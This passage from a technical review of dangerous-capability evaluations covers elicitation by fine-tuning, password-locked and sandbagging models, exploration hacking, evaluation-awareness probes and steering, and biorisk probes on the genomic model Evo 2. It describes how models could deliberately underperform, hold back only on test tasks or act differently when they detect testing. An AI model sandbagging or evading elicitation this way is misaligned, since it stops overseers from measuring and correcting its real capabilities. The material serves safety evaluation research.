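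The threshold decision should rest on the unadjusted score, but the adjusted score is still useful for other questions. A high value may mean that a developer trained the model on specialised biology data, and a very low one may indicate successful knowledge removal or sandbagging. The gap between twin tasks shouldn't decide the threshold either. A change in the gap can reveal withholding, but the gap doesn't measure capability, because a brilliant virologist would do well on both tasks and so the gap would be small.

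### How FUSE combines its scores

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures capability and safe behaviour separately and does not subtract general ability. It reports three results for each of 12 commercial models tested on chemistry and biology. Knowledge is based on 3,773 multiple-choice questions, analysed with item response theory. Defence is how well the model resists five rounds of increasingly insistent harmful requests. Harm is how often the model complies with open-ended questions and how usable its answers are.

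The three results have different units, so the researchers never add them up. The separate results show that Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge but defence scores 29.7 points apart on a 100-point scale.

The only combined figure is within the harm result:

expected harm = share of questions answered × average severity of the answers

GPT-3.5 Turbo answered every question, and its answers had a severity of 69.6, so its expected harm (answer rate times severity) was also 69.6. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 89.5% of the questions with answers that had a severity of 77.1, so its expected harm was 69.0. These totals are nearly equal, but someone who kept rephrasing the questions DeepSeek refused might get more dangerous answers from it than from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

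The figure also depends on filters outside the model. Claude Opus 4.8 returned empty replies to 17% of the harm questions, apparently because a filter had blocked them. Counting those replies as safe gives an expected harm of 63.9, below GPT-3.5 Turbo's. Assuming the model would have answered those questions like the rest gives 77.2, the highest of the 12 models. The severity scores are also not calibrated to an absolute standard. The judge model rated answers 18.4 points higher on average than three human experts did, so Jin and colleagues use the scores to compare models, not to measure absolute risk.

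The knowledge score corrects for guessing and each question's difficulty, but not for a model's willingness to answer. Wrong, empty and unreadable answers all count as wrong, so the score doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance. Most questions cover ordinary science, and only 304 concern specific hazards, which should limit refusals.

The biology result still looks odd. Accuracy fell from 84.7% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 78.4% with Opus 4.8, while chemistry accuracy rose from 71.2% to 78.6%. The newer model may know less biology, or a refusal or filter may have blocked some questions. Counting empty replies separately from wrong answers would be the quickest way to find out.

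## Does fine-tuning remove the dependence on wording?

Unlike matched controls and calibration, which adjust a score after the test, fine-tuning changes the model beforehand. The tester trains the model briefly on correct solutions to similar tasks, so it no longer has to infer from the prompt what kind of answer will count. In the formula for *p*, this should bring the wording effect *w* close to zero. If the training also stops the model from refusing or sandbagging, it raises the willingness *a* as well. But training can also raise the capability itself, *θ*, in which case the score includes capability that the model didn't have before the tester trained it.

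### Scores before and after training

No published study appears to have measured how much a hazard test's scores vary with wording before and after fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from model rankings on ordinary benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) trained each model just before the test by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Before this training, the models ranked differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two sets of mathematics questions. Afterward, the two rankings were much more alike, so some of the disagreement probably came from each model's familiarity with each kind of question. Unfamiliar wording may affect scores in the same way.

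Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Exploration Hacking*. They built a version of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, that did worse on WMDP's biology questions when a tag in the prompt marked the question as part of an evaluation. It scored 80% with the tag. They then fine-tuned it on 2,560 examples of good answers, about half of which carried the tag. After ten training steps it scored 98% with the tag, as high as an unaltered model reached after reinforcement learning.

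Reinforcement learning had the opposite effect on the altered model. Its accuracy rose on questions without the tag and fell on questions with it, even though the training rewarded correct answers in both cases. Such training can only strengthen answers that the model tries, so it can do little to improve a model that avoids good answers. Jang and colleagues call this avoidance exploration hacking.

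Fine-tuning on correct examples can therefore remove a dependence on wording, at least when researchers created that dependence deliberately and covered it in the training data. Testers usually won't know which detail of a prompt matters, so it makes sense to vary the wording of the training examples too.

### When a fine-tuned score limits the risk

A low score after fine-tuning is better evidence that a model lacks a capability than a low score from prompting, but only under certain assumptions. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out these assumptions.

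Outsiders may work harder on the model than the testers did. The developer can assess this risk by comparing the labour and skill available to each group. A team of 100 full-time contractors can probably do more than a lone terrorist, but it can't match everyone who will ever work on a freely downloadable model. Redwood proposes repeating the tests as public methods improve, which helps only while the developer still controls the model.

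The other concern is that the model will do more in real use than it did in the test. A developer that relies on prompting a helpful-only model has to list the ways the model might underperform, and argue that each is unlikely or that training has removed it. A general reluctance to cause harm would probably show up in helpful-only training, where developers can remove it, but sandbagging confined to a few strategically important tasks might never show up there.

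In 2025, Redwood's author doubted that models could sandbag so selectively. Jang and colleagues have since found that frontier models can reason explicitly about holding back during training if they know enough about how the training works. The models were limited more by their inclination to act on such plans than by their ability to form them.

Fine-tuning on the dangerous task avoids some of this uncertainty. It works only if a model that underperforms on the test tasks also underperforms on the training tasks, the training penalises that underperformance, and the penalty changes the model's behaviour.

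The training tasks may miss the behaviour because there are so few of them. In Redwood's example, a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model holds back on only one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task ends up in the test set, so the model is never trained on it. Developers may also deliberately make the two sets different to avoid teaching the skill they want to test, which makes it easier for a model to hold back only on the test. The model could also recognise the demonstrations as someone else's writing, imitate them during training, and return to underperforming when it writes its own answers.

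Training on demonstrations penalises underperformance only if the demonstrations are at least as good as the best the model can do. People may be unable to write such demonstrations, or may solve the task in a way that doesn't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to imitate the humans might make them worse. Extra human effort can partly make up for these problems, since an expert can spend a week on an example that an agent would produce in five minutes.

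Demonstrations from weaker models can also work. Jang and colleagues restored the coding performance of another altered 14-billion-parameter model in 80 to 100 training steps, using filtered examples from a 4-billion-parameter model. However, those examples were good solutions, and for the most advanced dangerous tasks, no person or model may be able to provide them.

Redwood expects that training will usually remove the behaviour it penalises. "Do not sandbag" is a simple rule, and a few examples should be enough to teach it, just as a few examples can remove refusals. Exceptions include underperformance so rare that it hardly affects the average error, and skills that a model picks up while working on a task for weeks, which training may not reach. A very capable model might also interfere with its own training (gradient hacking), but Redwood considers this speculative and worries more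 about ordinary failures, such as having too few examples. To counter exploration hacking, people could suggest promising strategies and check whether the model tries them.

### Models built to hide a skill

Researchers test these assumptions on models trained to hide a known skill. Most of these models, like Cedar and Oak, have a password that restores their full performance, so researchers can measure the hidden skill. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) found that a few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the skill, even when the demonstrations came from a restricted subject area. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with worked examples, training against refusals and fine-tuning on demonstrations. According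 to Jang and colleagues' summary, the methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested several methods under harder conditions, because the investigators did not know which of five models were sandbagging. The two that sandbagged were Cedar, which underperformed broadly, and Oak, which underperformed only on hacking challenges that required tools. The table combines results from the game with the researchers' later analysis.

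| Method | Cedar | Oak | Harmless models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | Smaller gains than some harmless models | 8 points on hacking | Often gained as much or more |
| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain | (not a useful comparison) |
| Training on a different task | Large gains from most tasks | Did not reveal the hidden skill | Up to 10 points in one comparison |
| Training on one solution to the same kind of task | Rose above its level with the password | 35 points on hacking | Sometimes 10 points, and far more on noughts and crosses |

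The investigators tried worked examples and sixteen system prompts, some with no obvious connection to the task, such as Bible verses. Different harmless models responded to different prompts, so the investigators never found a principled way to tell a suspicious gain from an innocent one.

Training against refusals failed because neither model was refusing. Both imitated the honest mistakes of a weaker model. Training on other tasks couldn't reveal Oak's hacking skill because Oak wasn't holding back on those tasks. Redwood warns about this failure when training and test tasks differ. Only a demonstration of a hacking challenge addressed the behaviour directly. Adding random noise to the models' internal activations gave ambiguous results. With a lot of effort, it might have worked nearly as well as fine-tuning, but it also raised false alarms.

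Both sandbagging models came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers caution that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. Redwood adds that such experiments can only show whether a method recovers performance researchers can already observe, not that it would find a capability nobody knows about. Redwood still thinks success on several very different kinds of purpose-built model would be fairly strong evidence.

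Fine-tuning was much better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Even with training allowed, the investigators judged only two of the five models correctly. They ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking tasks, but they also misinterpreted the harmless models' gains from training.

### When training teaches the skill

Noughts and crosses is the clearest case of such a gain. After training on one winning game, most models scored close to 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves they had learned from that game.

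Oak's result is harder to interpret. The password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, and training added another 22. Some of that further gain may be new skill, and some may be existing skill that the password failed to unlock. The researchers also kept whichever version of the trained model scored highest on the test, which inflates the score just as picking the best of many prompts does.

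If fine-tuning teaches a model a new skill, whether counting that skill is an error depends on the claim being evaluated. If outsiders can download the model and train it themselves, a skill that takes one example to teach is nearly as worrying as one the model already had. If they can only send prompts, counting the taught skill overstates what they could get from the model. Whatever access outsiders have, a developer who wants to know whether a model sandbagged has to distinguish taught skills from those it already had.

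Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure what training adds, in bits. The measure starts from how much each example surprises the model. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of one half, the surprise is 1 bit, and at one eighth it is 3 bits. In general it is −log₂ of the probability. For *n* training examples:

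excess description length = (*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓ*ₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here *ℓ*ᵢ is the surprise of example *i* just before the model first trains on it, and *L* is the finished model's average surprise on new examples. The difference is the useful information the model has absorbed. If the training answers are random, the model can memorise them but gets no better at predicting new ones, so the measure stays near zero.

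Suppose a model can do arithmetic, but its response to "What is 2 + 2?" could follow any of eight equally likely rules, such as giving the number, calling it a simple addition problem, or writing "2 × 2". Each rule leads to a different response, so the first training example identifies the right one and provides 3 bits of information. Later examples add none, so training reveals the model's existing skill with 3 bits in total, however many examples the tester uses.

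Now suppose the task requires 100 unrelated facts that the model has never seen. Each example covers one of them at random, with 3 bits of surprise the first time and none after that. With *q* = 0.99, the chance that an example misses a particular fact, the expected total is:

3 × [100 × (1 − *q*ⁿ) − *n* × *q*ⁿ]

The first part is the surprise from facts that were in the model's training data. The second part subtracts the surprise that remains after training because the model can't predict facts that weren't in that data.

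| Training examples | Revealing: total bits | Revealing: bits per example | Teaching: total bits | Teaching: bits per example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 200 | 3 | 0.015 | 179 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

A tester can check whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it by training on sets of different sizes and plotting bits per example against set size. The curve falls from the start if training reveals the skill, but if training teaches it, the curve rises until the training set covers most of the facts and then falls.

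Experiments on ordinary tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, support the distinction. In *Bits That Count*, revealing a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, sometimes only a few bits from a single example. Donoway and colleagues also tested the distinction causally by first teaching models a skill such as multiplication. Later training on a related task then behaved like revealing a skill, and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information.

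*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* addresses the question by fine-tuning only a limited number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, while closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. Ten parameters of 32 bits each can store at most 320 bits, far too few for a large body of new knowledge, so most of that gain must have come from what the model already knew.

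The measure has weaknesses as a test for hidden capability. Learning an answer format takes few bits, so it can look like a revealed skill, and Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. The result also depends on training settings such as the learning rate, and the theory covers only training on examples, not reinforcement learning. A new skill may also take few bits to learn. The winning script for noughts and crosses probably contains very little information, so a low number of bits would not prove that the model could already play well.

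### How much elicitation is enough?

A tester can always add more examples, better tools or a larger computing budget. Shah and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear boundary about how much elicitation should be done". They cite a case where tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times. A cautious rule would be for testers to put in more effort, adjusted for quality, than an attacker probably would. Shah and colleagues think this rule is probably too conservative and a poor use of safety resources, and they leave the question open.

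That judgement is easier to accept for modest harms than for the most severe ones. It also depends on who the attackers are. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) distinguishes attackers by their technical ability, knowledge of the subject and the computing they can afford, so a tester could stop at a different point for a lone amateur than for a well-funded group.

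The protocol is a checklist for running these experiments. Researchers following it should set a baseline, decide what kind of analysis they will do, run a pilot, fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. AISI treats the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving norms. Its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, mainly to avoid repeating work. Those negative results are also much of the evidence for a claim that a model lacks a capability.

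Published research often omits details of how a model was tested. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. Only 18.4% of the full texts gave the date of the test. Among papers on reasoning models, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. The audit covers academic papers on ordinary applications, so it doesn't show how well developers document their dangerous-capability tests.

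Small shortfalls in elicitation can add up. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each preserve 90% of a model's performance, only 39% remains when all nine are combined. This is only an illustration, because real settings interact and can compensate for one another. Gringras and Salahshoor also propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model version and test settings.

A report on a fine-tuned model should also state how many demonstrations the tester used, who or what produced them, how closely they resembled the test, and whether the tester chose the final version of the model by its test score. It would also help to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill and report how much that model improved.

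## Can a capability be read from a model's internal activations?

Fine-tuning can expose a hidden skill, but it changes the model. Testers would rather detect the skill in the unchanged model, regardless of how it answers. To do this, they record its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer while processing a prompt. So far, researchers have mostly used activations to find out whether a model distinguishes tests from real use or has stored a fact. A model can do both and still be unable to complete a dangerous task.

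### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations as its input. To build one that detects tests, a researcher runs the model on some prompts from tests and some from real use, and records the activations *h* at one layer. The simplest probe is the difference between the two averages:

*v* = (average *h* over tests) − (average *h* over real use)

A new prompt's score is *v* · *h*, the sum of the activations after each is multiplied by the matching number in *v*. A high score means "test". Logistic regression, the other common method, adjusts *v* until the scores predict the labels as well as possible.

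A probe picks up any feature that predicts its labels. Suppose a model has only two activations. The first is 5 when a prompt is laid out like a benchmark question and 0 when it reads like casual chat. The second is 1 when the prompt comes from a test and 0 when it comes from a real user. The table compares a probe built from benchmark-style tests and casual real requests with one built from all four combinations of style and source.

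| Prompt | Activations | Score, two kinds in training | Score, all four kinds in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test, benchmark format | (5, 1) | 26 | 1 |
| Test, casual format | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Real request, benchmark format | (5, 0) | 25 | 0 |
| Real request, casual format | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

When the probe is trained on two kinds of prompt, *v* is (5, 1), so the probe mostly measures format. It still separates its training prompts perfectly, so the researcher would see nothing wrong. With all four kinds, format no longer predicts the label, so *v* becomes (0, 1) and the probe measures only the prompt's purpose.

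Researchers can balance only the features they think of. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that probes are also limited to finding concepts that someone has defined precisely enough to label.

### Test context or benchmark format?

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) ran this comparison on Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark-style tests came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, and the casual real requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote some of the real requests as multiple-choice or word problems. The casual tests were the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

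The standard probe was trained only on benchmark-style tests and casual real requests, matched for length. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as a test.

| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Real request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

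The standard probe therefore detected benchmark format. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the real requests in an academic tone without changing their layout, the probe classified almost none of them as tests, so formal language alone was not enough to trigger it. The results were similar at every layer Devbunova reports.

The second probe's success is less certain than the standard probe's failure. The second probe was tested on prompts from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. MuTual's opening lines are shorter than the other prompts, and without the rest of the dialogue and the question, little in them shows that they are part of a test. A probe that catches all of them may therefore be detecting features specific to MuTual.

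Another of Devbunova's results fits this suspicion. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as a test. A probe that had learned what tests have in common should have flagged at least some of them. The study also covers only one small model.

An earlier probe gave nearly the opposite result on safety tests. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built a probe for the larger Llama 3.3 70B and applied it to four sets of prompts about deception. It classified 94% of the prompts in a sandbagging set as test-like and all of those in an insider-trading set, but only 37% in a set called AI Liar. The two studies used different models and prompts, so they don't directly contradict each other. But a tester's conclusion about whether safety tests look artificial could have depended heavily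 on which probe they used.

### How much depends on the probe's own prompts

Researchers also have to choose the prompts that define the probe. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six announcements of a test and six of real use, which gives 36 pairs. Every pair framed the same tasks, so only the announcement differed.

Two probes built from the same pair but different tasks pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). The similarity between probes built from different pairs was only 0.37.

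The choice of pair also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of tests. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and Noël could produce either result by changing the announcement.

Noël applied generalisability theory, the method used for essay exams, to these scores. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8% of the variation. The coefficient *G* was 0.018 for a single pair. Unlimited test items would raise it to only 0.021, while unlimited pairs would raise it to 0.54. These figures come from four related models. In another family, *G* was as high as 0.26, still far below the usual target of 0.80.

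The prompts used to score these probes also have a format problem. In a common set of 400, the tests are multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, and the rest are ordinary user requests. Noël found that a classifier that only counted words could separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Nguyen and colleagues had compared their probe, which reached 0.816 on the same set, with two baselines based on prompt length and special characters. Both baselines stayed below 0.6, but neither used word choice.

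Comparing a word counter trained on the labels with a probe that never sees them is unfair to the probe, so Noël also scored probes trained on scrambled labels. For one published study, these probes reached 70 to 116% of the reported values, partly because researchers usually report the best layer and count a score below 0.5 as a success by reversing the probe's predictions. With dozens of layers to choose from, some layer will look good by luck, just as the best of many prompts does.

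### A signal that outlasts the model's answers

Nayan and colleagues, who ran behavioural experiments on 37 models, used the same prompts to study activations. In nearly every model, they found a layer where a probe distinguished tests from real use better than the model itself did when asked about chat transcripts. The highest AUROC was 0.860, in Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The average across all of that model's layers was only 0.556, so the probe's performance depends heavily on the choice of layer.

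They added text to Gemma 2 9B's prompts and compared the model's own answers with the predictions of a logistic-regression probe trained only on the original prompts.

| Added text | Model's accuracy | Probe's AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| Instructions to reason and answer in a fixed format | 51.0% | 0.983 |
| A statement that the AI is undergoing testing | 42.7% | 0.991 |
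| The same statement, plus a warning that training could change the AI's values | 33.8% | 0.991 |

The statement about testing made the model 27.5 percentage points better at identifying tests and 57 points worse at identifying real requests. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the added text disrupted the model's answers but left its internal distinction between tests and real use intact. A simpler explanation is that the model, as it seems to have done, treated the statement as true, while the probe could still separate the original questions and requests by format because they remained in the prompts. A difference-of-means probe stayed near chance on the same prompts, so the result also depends on how the researcher builds the probe.

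Devbunova's crossed dataset is a better test because it controls for format. For ten Gemma models, the best layer's AUROC on that dataset was between 0.63 and 0.75, and the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. The activations may contain some information about purpose, but the signal is much weaker than an AUROC of 0.99 would suggest.

Nayan and colleagues then compared six measures of evaluation awareness across the models. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated, and it did not involve the probes. The correlation between the strength of the probe signal and how well a model recognised tests in its answers was −0.11, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A tester therefore can't use a probe score as a substitute for measuring what the model does.

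### Does changing the activations change behaviour?

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To check whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations while the model is working, which is called steering:

new *h* = *h* + *α* × *v*

The number *α* sets the strength, and its sign sets whether the change is towards "test" or "real use".

Steering one layer made almost no difference in three models that Nayan and colleagues tried. Steering three layers of Llama 3.1 8B at once towards "test" lowered its AUROC for recognising tests from 0.676 to 0.552, because the model began to classify nearly everything as a test. A random direction of the same strength left the score almost unchanged, at 0.685. Steering away from "test" lowered the score to 0.601, but the random direction lowered it nearly as much, to 0.608. The evidence that this particular direction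 matters is therefore good when steering towards "test" but poor when steering away from it.

The same steering changed how often the model complied with harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points (15 of 200 requests). The model complied more when steered towards "test" and less when steered towards "real use". The steered model also scored 1 to 3 points lower on ordinary mathematics and knowledge questions, so steering during a capability test may slightly reduce the capability being tested.

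Heidari and colleagues extended this work to six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built each probe from just 16 pairs of prompts, which told the model it was talking to either a real user or an AI evaluator. At its best layer, every probe separated an honesty test from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7. But for individual prompts, the probe score correlated at less than 0.19 with whether the model mentioned being tested. In four of the six models, random directions did at least as well.

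Steering towards "test" made models mention tests more. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating rose by about 0.2 in Olmo 3 32B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 1.5 in Qwen3 8B. Steering towards "real use" could hardly reduce the rating because it was already close to zero. Qwen3 32B gave empty responses at some settings.

The Olmo developers publish versions of their models from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could see when the distinction between tests and conversations appears. The base model already had it before instruction tuning, which made it clearer. After that, the direction hardly changed. A model can therefore learn the distinction just by predicting text, without having any reason to hide a skill.

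### Finding stored knowledge without labels

A tester who wants to know whether a model has stored a hazardous fact may not have correct answers to train a probe on. Contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, looks for a direction without labels. It uses pairs of prompts that give opposite answers, such as "Cats are mammals. Yes." and "Cats are mammals. No." If the probe gives the two versions the probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, its training minimises:

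loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term penalises a probe that assigns 50% to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

A probe could also reach a low loss by ignoring the facts and calling every "Yes" version true. To prevent this, the method normalises the activations before training. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, divides by their standard deviation, and does the same for the "No" versions:

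normalised *h*⁺ = (*h*⁺ − *μ*⁺) / *σ*⁺ and normalised *h*⁻ = (*h*⁻ − *μ*⁻) / *σ*⁻

Here *μ* and *σ* are each group's average and standard deviation. Both groups now have an average of zero, so the word "Yes" by itself no longer reveals the answer.

This step fails when the prompts contain another prominent feature. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) added one irrelevant word, such as "banana", to half of their prompts and another, such as "shed", to the rest. Both versions of a pair had the same word, so its effect should have cancelled out. But a model may represent combinations of features, in which case the difference between the two versions still depends on the word.

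Suppose the gap along one direction is 3 with "banana" and 1 with "shed". Normalisation removes the average gap of 2, which leaves +1 for "banana" and −1 for "shed". The two versions of each pair still get opposite scores, so the loss is low, but the probe has learned to sort prompts by the irrelevant word.

Cluster-Norm averages the two activations in each pair, groups similar pairs with a clustering algorithm, and normalises each group separately. In the example, it subtracts 3 from the gaps in the "banana" group and 1 from those in the "shed" group, which removes the distraction. It doesn't remove the correct answer, because every pair contains one true and one false version. Averaging them hides which is which, so the algorithm can't group the pairs by truth.

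In a test on film reviews with Mistral 7B, the distracting words reduced the accuracy of contrast-consistent search to 53%, barely better than guessing. Cluster-Norm raised it to 77%, and a probe trained with labels reached 94%. When the distraction was instead the opinion of a fictional expert called Alice, Cluster-Norm raised accuracy from 56% to 77%.

It did not help when Laurito and colleagues changed the prompt template. They asked the model to judge true and false claims using three templates: a plain question, instructions to be literal and careful, and the same instructions addressed to a "Professor Smith".

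| Method | Plain question | Careful instructions | Professor Smith |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrast-consistent search | 66% | 73% | 76% |
| With Cluster-Norm | 65% | 74% | 76% |
| Probe trained with labels | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Every prompt within a template had the same added text, so that text didn't split the prompts into distracting groups. Laurito and colleagues conclude that the template changes the knowledge feature itself, perhaps because the model imitates a more careful speaker. The labelled probe did equally well with all three templates, which suggests the information was always present but was harder to find without labels when the prompt used the plain question. Normalisation can remove something a prompt adds to the activations, but it can't undo a change in how the model represents the answer.

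Schouten and Bloem (2025) explained more of the method's failures in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. They found that its accuracy on some datasets depended on the random starting point of training, and on one dataset it averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 16 points. They also showed that the second term of the loss pushes the probe towards whichever direction varies most, even when that direction has nothing to do with truth. Their version has similar accuracy and an exact solution that needs no random start, but it doesn't address the change of template.

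Other label-free methods have since outperformed contrast-consistent search. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared it with a new algorithm on three ordinary benchmarks. The new algorithm scored 77% to contrast-consistent search's 67% on mathematics problems, 91% to 63% on TruthfulQA, and 68% to 53% on Alpaca.

### Probes for sandbagging

If a probe could detect when a model fails deliberately, a tester would know which low scores to distrust. Probes have worked well on simple planted behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on a model with a hidden trigger for harmful actions. A linear probe identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99, even though the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful actions.

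The five models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* were a harder test because the red team could also give harmless models odd habits. Probes for deception correctly identified one of the two sandbagging models on many tasks, but they also falsely flagged harmless models, such as ones that habitually used double negatives. The investigators found the probe results hard to calibrate and therefore hard to trust. Before they were allowed to train the models, the investigators wrongly flagged all three harmless ones. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that such probes also vary between models and transfer poorly from one type of deception to another.

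Nguyen and colleagues tried to recover hidden knowledge with a test-awareness probe. Llama 3.3 70B answered 58.6% of 1,000 WMDP questions correctly, but 15.6% when the prompt told it to sandbag. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, or about 2 points. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the model was in real use recovered 83%, or about 36 points.

Steering was also tested with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into more interpretable parts, and the best feature recovered 25% of the loss. However, a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered almost 22%, so an improvement under steering doesn't show that the feature is related to sandbagging. The model was also failing because it was instructed to, not for reasons of its own.

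### Can a probe detect a hazardous capability itself?

A probe is trained on examples with different labels. This works for detecting test context, because the same model can be given both tests and real requests. But a capability belongs to the whole model, so every prompt would have the same label. Training on several models, some capable and some not, doesn't easily solve this, because the same position in two models' activations can represent different things. A researcher could instead train a probe to predict which tasks one model will solve, but the probe might just learn to recognise easy tasks.

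Success on a long task is also hard to predict from activations recorded while the model reads the prompt. Whether an agent breaks into a network, for example, depends on the errors it encounters and how it recovers from them, all of which happens later. Nobody appears to have published a probe that predicts whether a language model can complete a dangerous task from start to finish.

Many probes for hazardous subject matter detect dangerous content rather than the model's capability. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B that identified harmful text with F1 scores of 83 to 99% (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers have turned probes from a research tool into monitors for misuse. Such a monitor can detect a request for a weapon even if the model would give a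 useless answer.

Other probes test for hazardous knowledge that developers have tried to remove. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) trained decoders to turn a model's activations into text. After several removal methods, the decoders recovered more of the supposedly forgotten information than the model's answers revealed. The experiments used several datasets, including WMDP's biology questions. The paper suggests that ordinary linear probes can miss such remnants, so a low score from one is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Researchers also need a control when a powerful decoder scores high, because it may have learned some of the answers during its own training.

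The closest work to a probe of hazardous capability studies Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. To limit misuse, its developers trained it without sequences from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model could still help predict the properties of such viruses.

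The model's output had a correlation of only 0.03 with the measured effects of mutations. A linear probe on its activations reached 0.16 on a similar set, about the same as a model whose developers had not removed viruses from the training data. Another probe, trained on 37 influenza strains, predicted how lethal 332 others are in mice, and its predictions had a correlation of up to 0.46 with the measurements.

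Wei and colleagues also ran the same probes on Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on genetic sequences. Evo 2's correlation with lethality was 0.46, 77% higher than Llama's, which puts Llama at about 0.26. Llama thus reaches more than half of Evo 2's correlation even though it should have learned almost nothing about viruses, presumably because the probe detects simple patterns in the sequences. Only the improvement over Llama is evidence of what Evo 2 learned. The 0.46 is also the best result from many layers.

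These probes come closer to measuring capability because an attacker might want the predictions themselves. Anyone can download Evo 2 and train the same probe, so the model and probe together are a usable tool, even if the model alone performs badly. But ranking viruses is only one of many steps, and Wei and colleagues consider the correlations too modest to exploit readily.

The same kind of probe can also help defenders. In *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes*, Guntoro, Dack and colleagues (2026) used Evo 2's activations to find genes in environmental samples, with an AUROC of up to 0.977 for antibiotic resistance genes and 0.833 for genes that make bacteria more harmful. These figures measure how well the probes screen sequences, not whether Evo 2 could design a dangerous one.
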